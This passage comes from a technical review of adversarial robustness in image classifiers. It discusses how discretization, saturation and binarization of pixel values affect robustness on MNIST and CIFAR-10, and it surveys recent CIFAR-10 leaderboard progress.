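Accuracy was very low without noise. Discretization added little accuracy at the smallest budget but 18 points at the largest. Choosing the colours for each image also helped, since the smooth variant's accuracy at 4/255 fell to 15.9% with eight fixed colours.

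The smooth variant has usable gradients, so gradient masking by the rounding step cannot explain its results. However, the attack ran for only ten steps, which is short against a randomized defence, so the true figures may be lower. Zhang and Liang report a drop in clean accuracy from 97.1% to 88.6%, and they did not test CIFAR-10. On MNIST, their method made an adversarially trained network less robust.

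*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found a smaller benefit from adding randomness to bit-depth reduction. Its attack on 100 ImageNet images combined BPDA with averaging over random draws. A distortion below 0.02 was enough to cause a confident error without randomness, but the attack needed more than 0.025 or 0.035 with it, depending on the strength of the randomization. Randomness makes the attack somewhat harder but does not give photographs the gaps that a threshold needs.

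### Making photographs more like digits

If the distribution of pixel values is the cause, changing it should change robustness. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested this in both directions in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They pushed the colour values of CIFAR-10 towards 0 and 1, which they call saturation, and blurred MNIST digits to create more greys.

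Saturation at level p replaces each value x by

sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, lower levels pull values towards the middle, and an infinite level rounds every value to 0 or 1. At level 8, for example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at level 16 it becomes 0.91. For the digits, Ding and colleagues averaged each pixel with its neighbours and kept the brighter of the average and the original. This surrounds the white strokes with a grey halo.

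They trained one network normally and another adversarially on each version of CIFAR-10, then attacked the second with ten steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Saturation level | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
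| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Up to level 16, an ordinary network lost only about two points of clean accuracy, while robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.4%. At the infinite level, the attack changed the adversarially trained network's answer on fewer than 1% of images. Nearly all the remaining errors were ones the network also made without an attack, as expected from the argument for exactly binary data.

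Robust accuracy fell as the digits became greyer. At a budget of 0.3, it was 98.1% on binarized digits, 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% on the most heavily blurred version, while clean accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.3%. The attack used only 40 steps, so the robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high, but this alone is unlikely to explain the 15-point drop.

Binarization also makes robustness easier to prove. Ding and colleagues used an existing method for training provably robust networks and obtained a guaranteed robust error of 3.00% on binarized digits, compared with 37.70% on the original digits.

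### Why saturation is not a defence

The attacker in these experiments changes the image after saturation, while a real attacker would change the photograph before any processing. Saturation pulls apart values that were almost equal. At level 16, it moves 127 and 128 on the 0-to-255 scale to about 64 and 191. An attacker who may change the saturated image by 8 can't turn one of these values into the other, but an attacker with access to the original photograph would only need a change of 1.

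Two studies rounded each colour value to 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues let the attacker act before the rounding, and their adversarially trained and retrained CIFAR-10 network kept 38.32% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, while Ding and colleagues let the attacker act afterwards, and theirs kept 79.7% at the same budget. The networks and attacks were not identical, but the clean accuracies were close, at 78.35% and 80.0%, so most of the gap probably comes from the order of the two steps.

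The same arithmetic suggests that adversarial training failed to find an easy solution at level 4. At that level, only colour values of exactly 127 or 128 are close enough to the middle for an attack of 8/255 to push them across, and these would make up less than 1% of values if they were evenly spread. A threshold at 0.5 in front of the network should therefore give a robust accuracy not far below 80%, the clean accuracy on fully binarized images, but adversarial training reached only 64.0%. Some of the later rise to 79.4% may have occurred because training found the threshold more easily, not because the data allowed more robustness.

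### The pixels or the classes

A rival explanation is that photographs are hard to defend because of the features that separate their classes. Handwritten sevens share a few bold strokes, but a network may tell cats from dogs by many faint details of texture, and a small change can erase any one of them.

Ding and colleagues give a theoretical example that supports this view. Every coordinate of the input is evenly spread between 0 and 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. In the other, it depends on whether the sum of all d coordinates exceeds d/2. The best classifier makes no errors on clean inputs in either task, but its robust errors are very different:

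first coordinate: 2ε

sum of coordinates: at least 1 − 1/(4dε²)

With 3,072 coordinates and ε = 8/255, the robust error is about 6% in the first task and at least 92% in the second. The distribution of pixel values is the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference. A threshold does not protect data whose values are evenly spread, though the task may still be robust for other reasons. If the data are exactly binary, a threshold protects them whatever the classes look like, as long as the perturbation budget is below half the scale.

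Xiong and colleagues list several properties of data that affect robustness besides the distribution of single pixels. It helps if classes are far apart and the examples within each class lie close together. High dimensionality reduces robustness and increases the number of examples needed. They also warn that most of these properties are hard to change one at a time. Saturation, for example, moves pixel values to the extremes but also pushes the classes further apart.

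Ding and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on MNIST by reducing the contrast of the binarized digits until the average distance between classes matched that of the blurred digits. The network's answers withstood the attack on 98.6% of the binarized digits, compared with 91.3% of the digits blurred over a 3 by 3 area, so distance between classes doesn't explain the whole effect. The reduced contrast still left black at about 0.09 and white at 0.91, both more than 0.3 from 0.5, so a threshold could undo the attack completely.

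They also ruled out the idea that saturated images are robust simply because the attacker has less room at the ends of the scale. Letting the attack push pixel values below 0 or above 1 hardly changed the results. On fully saturated CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.4%.

Ding and colleagues replaced each Fashion-MNIST clothing image with a black-and-white drawing of its edges, trained new networks, and attacked them in the same way as the digit networks. An ordinary network classified 88.3% of the drawings correctly, compared with 92.7% of the original images. But the adversarially trained network kept 86.6% accuracy under attack on the drawings, compared with 65.3% on the originals. Binary pixels thus made the network much more robust, even though the task was harder. As with saturation, the attacker could only alter the images after the conversion.

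Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The spread of pixel values explains why a threshold in front of the network can't remove the attack. Without a threshold, the robustness a network can reach depends on what separates the classes and on how well the network learns the features that survive an attack.

### Progress on CIFAR-10 without discretization

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen greatly while the images have stayed the same. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified about 46% of images correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed CIFAR-10 entries published up to 2024 in RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. The most robust entry classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on clean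 images, so robustness still noticeably lowers accuracy on them.

Most of this progress came from more data and computation. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a network reached 74% after adversarial training on 300 million images generated by a diffusion model. The original training set has 50,000 images. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The need for so many images fits an earlier observation by Chen and colleagues. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 images discretized to 50 colours, and it reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images but no more than 50% on new ones. The network therefore had enough capacity to resist attacks on images it had seen. Discretization had not removed the extra need for examples, although it does for binary data.

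The leaderboard's top entry adds one more step, from *MeanSparse* (2024). After the network is trained, the method replaces each internal value that is close to its average with that average. Like a threshold, this creates a flat region where small changes disappear. But it acts on features that adversarial training has already made fairly robust, and it adds only a little accuracy. Under a 50-step PGD attack, it raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 76.36% to 78.21%. Flat regions can also weaken gradient-based attacks, so some of that gain may not be real.

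Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a projection that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as the 74% network needed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes this ceiling partly to attacked images that also fool people. For those images, the assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the content intact is false.
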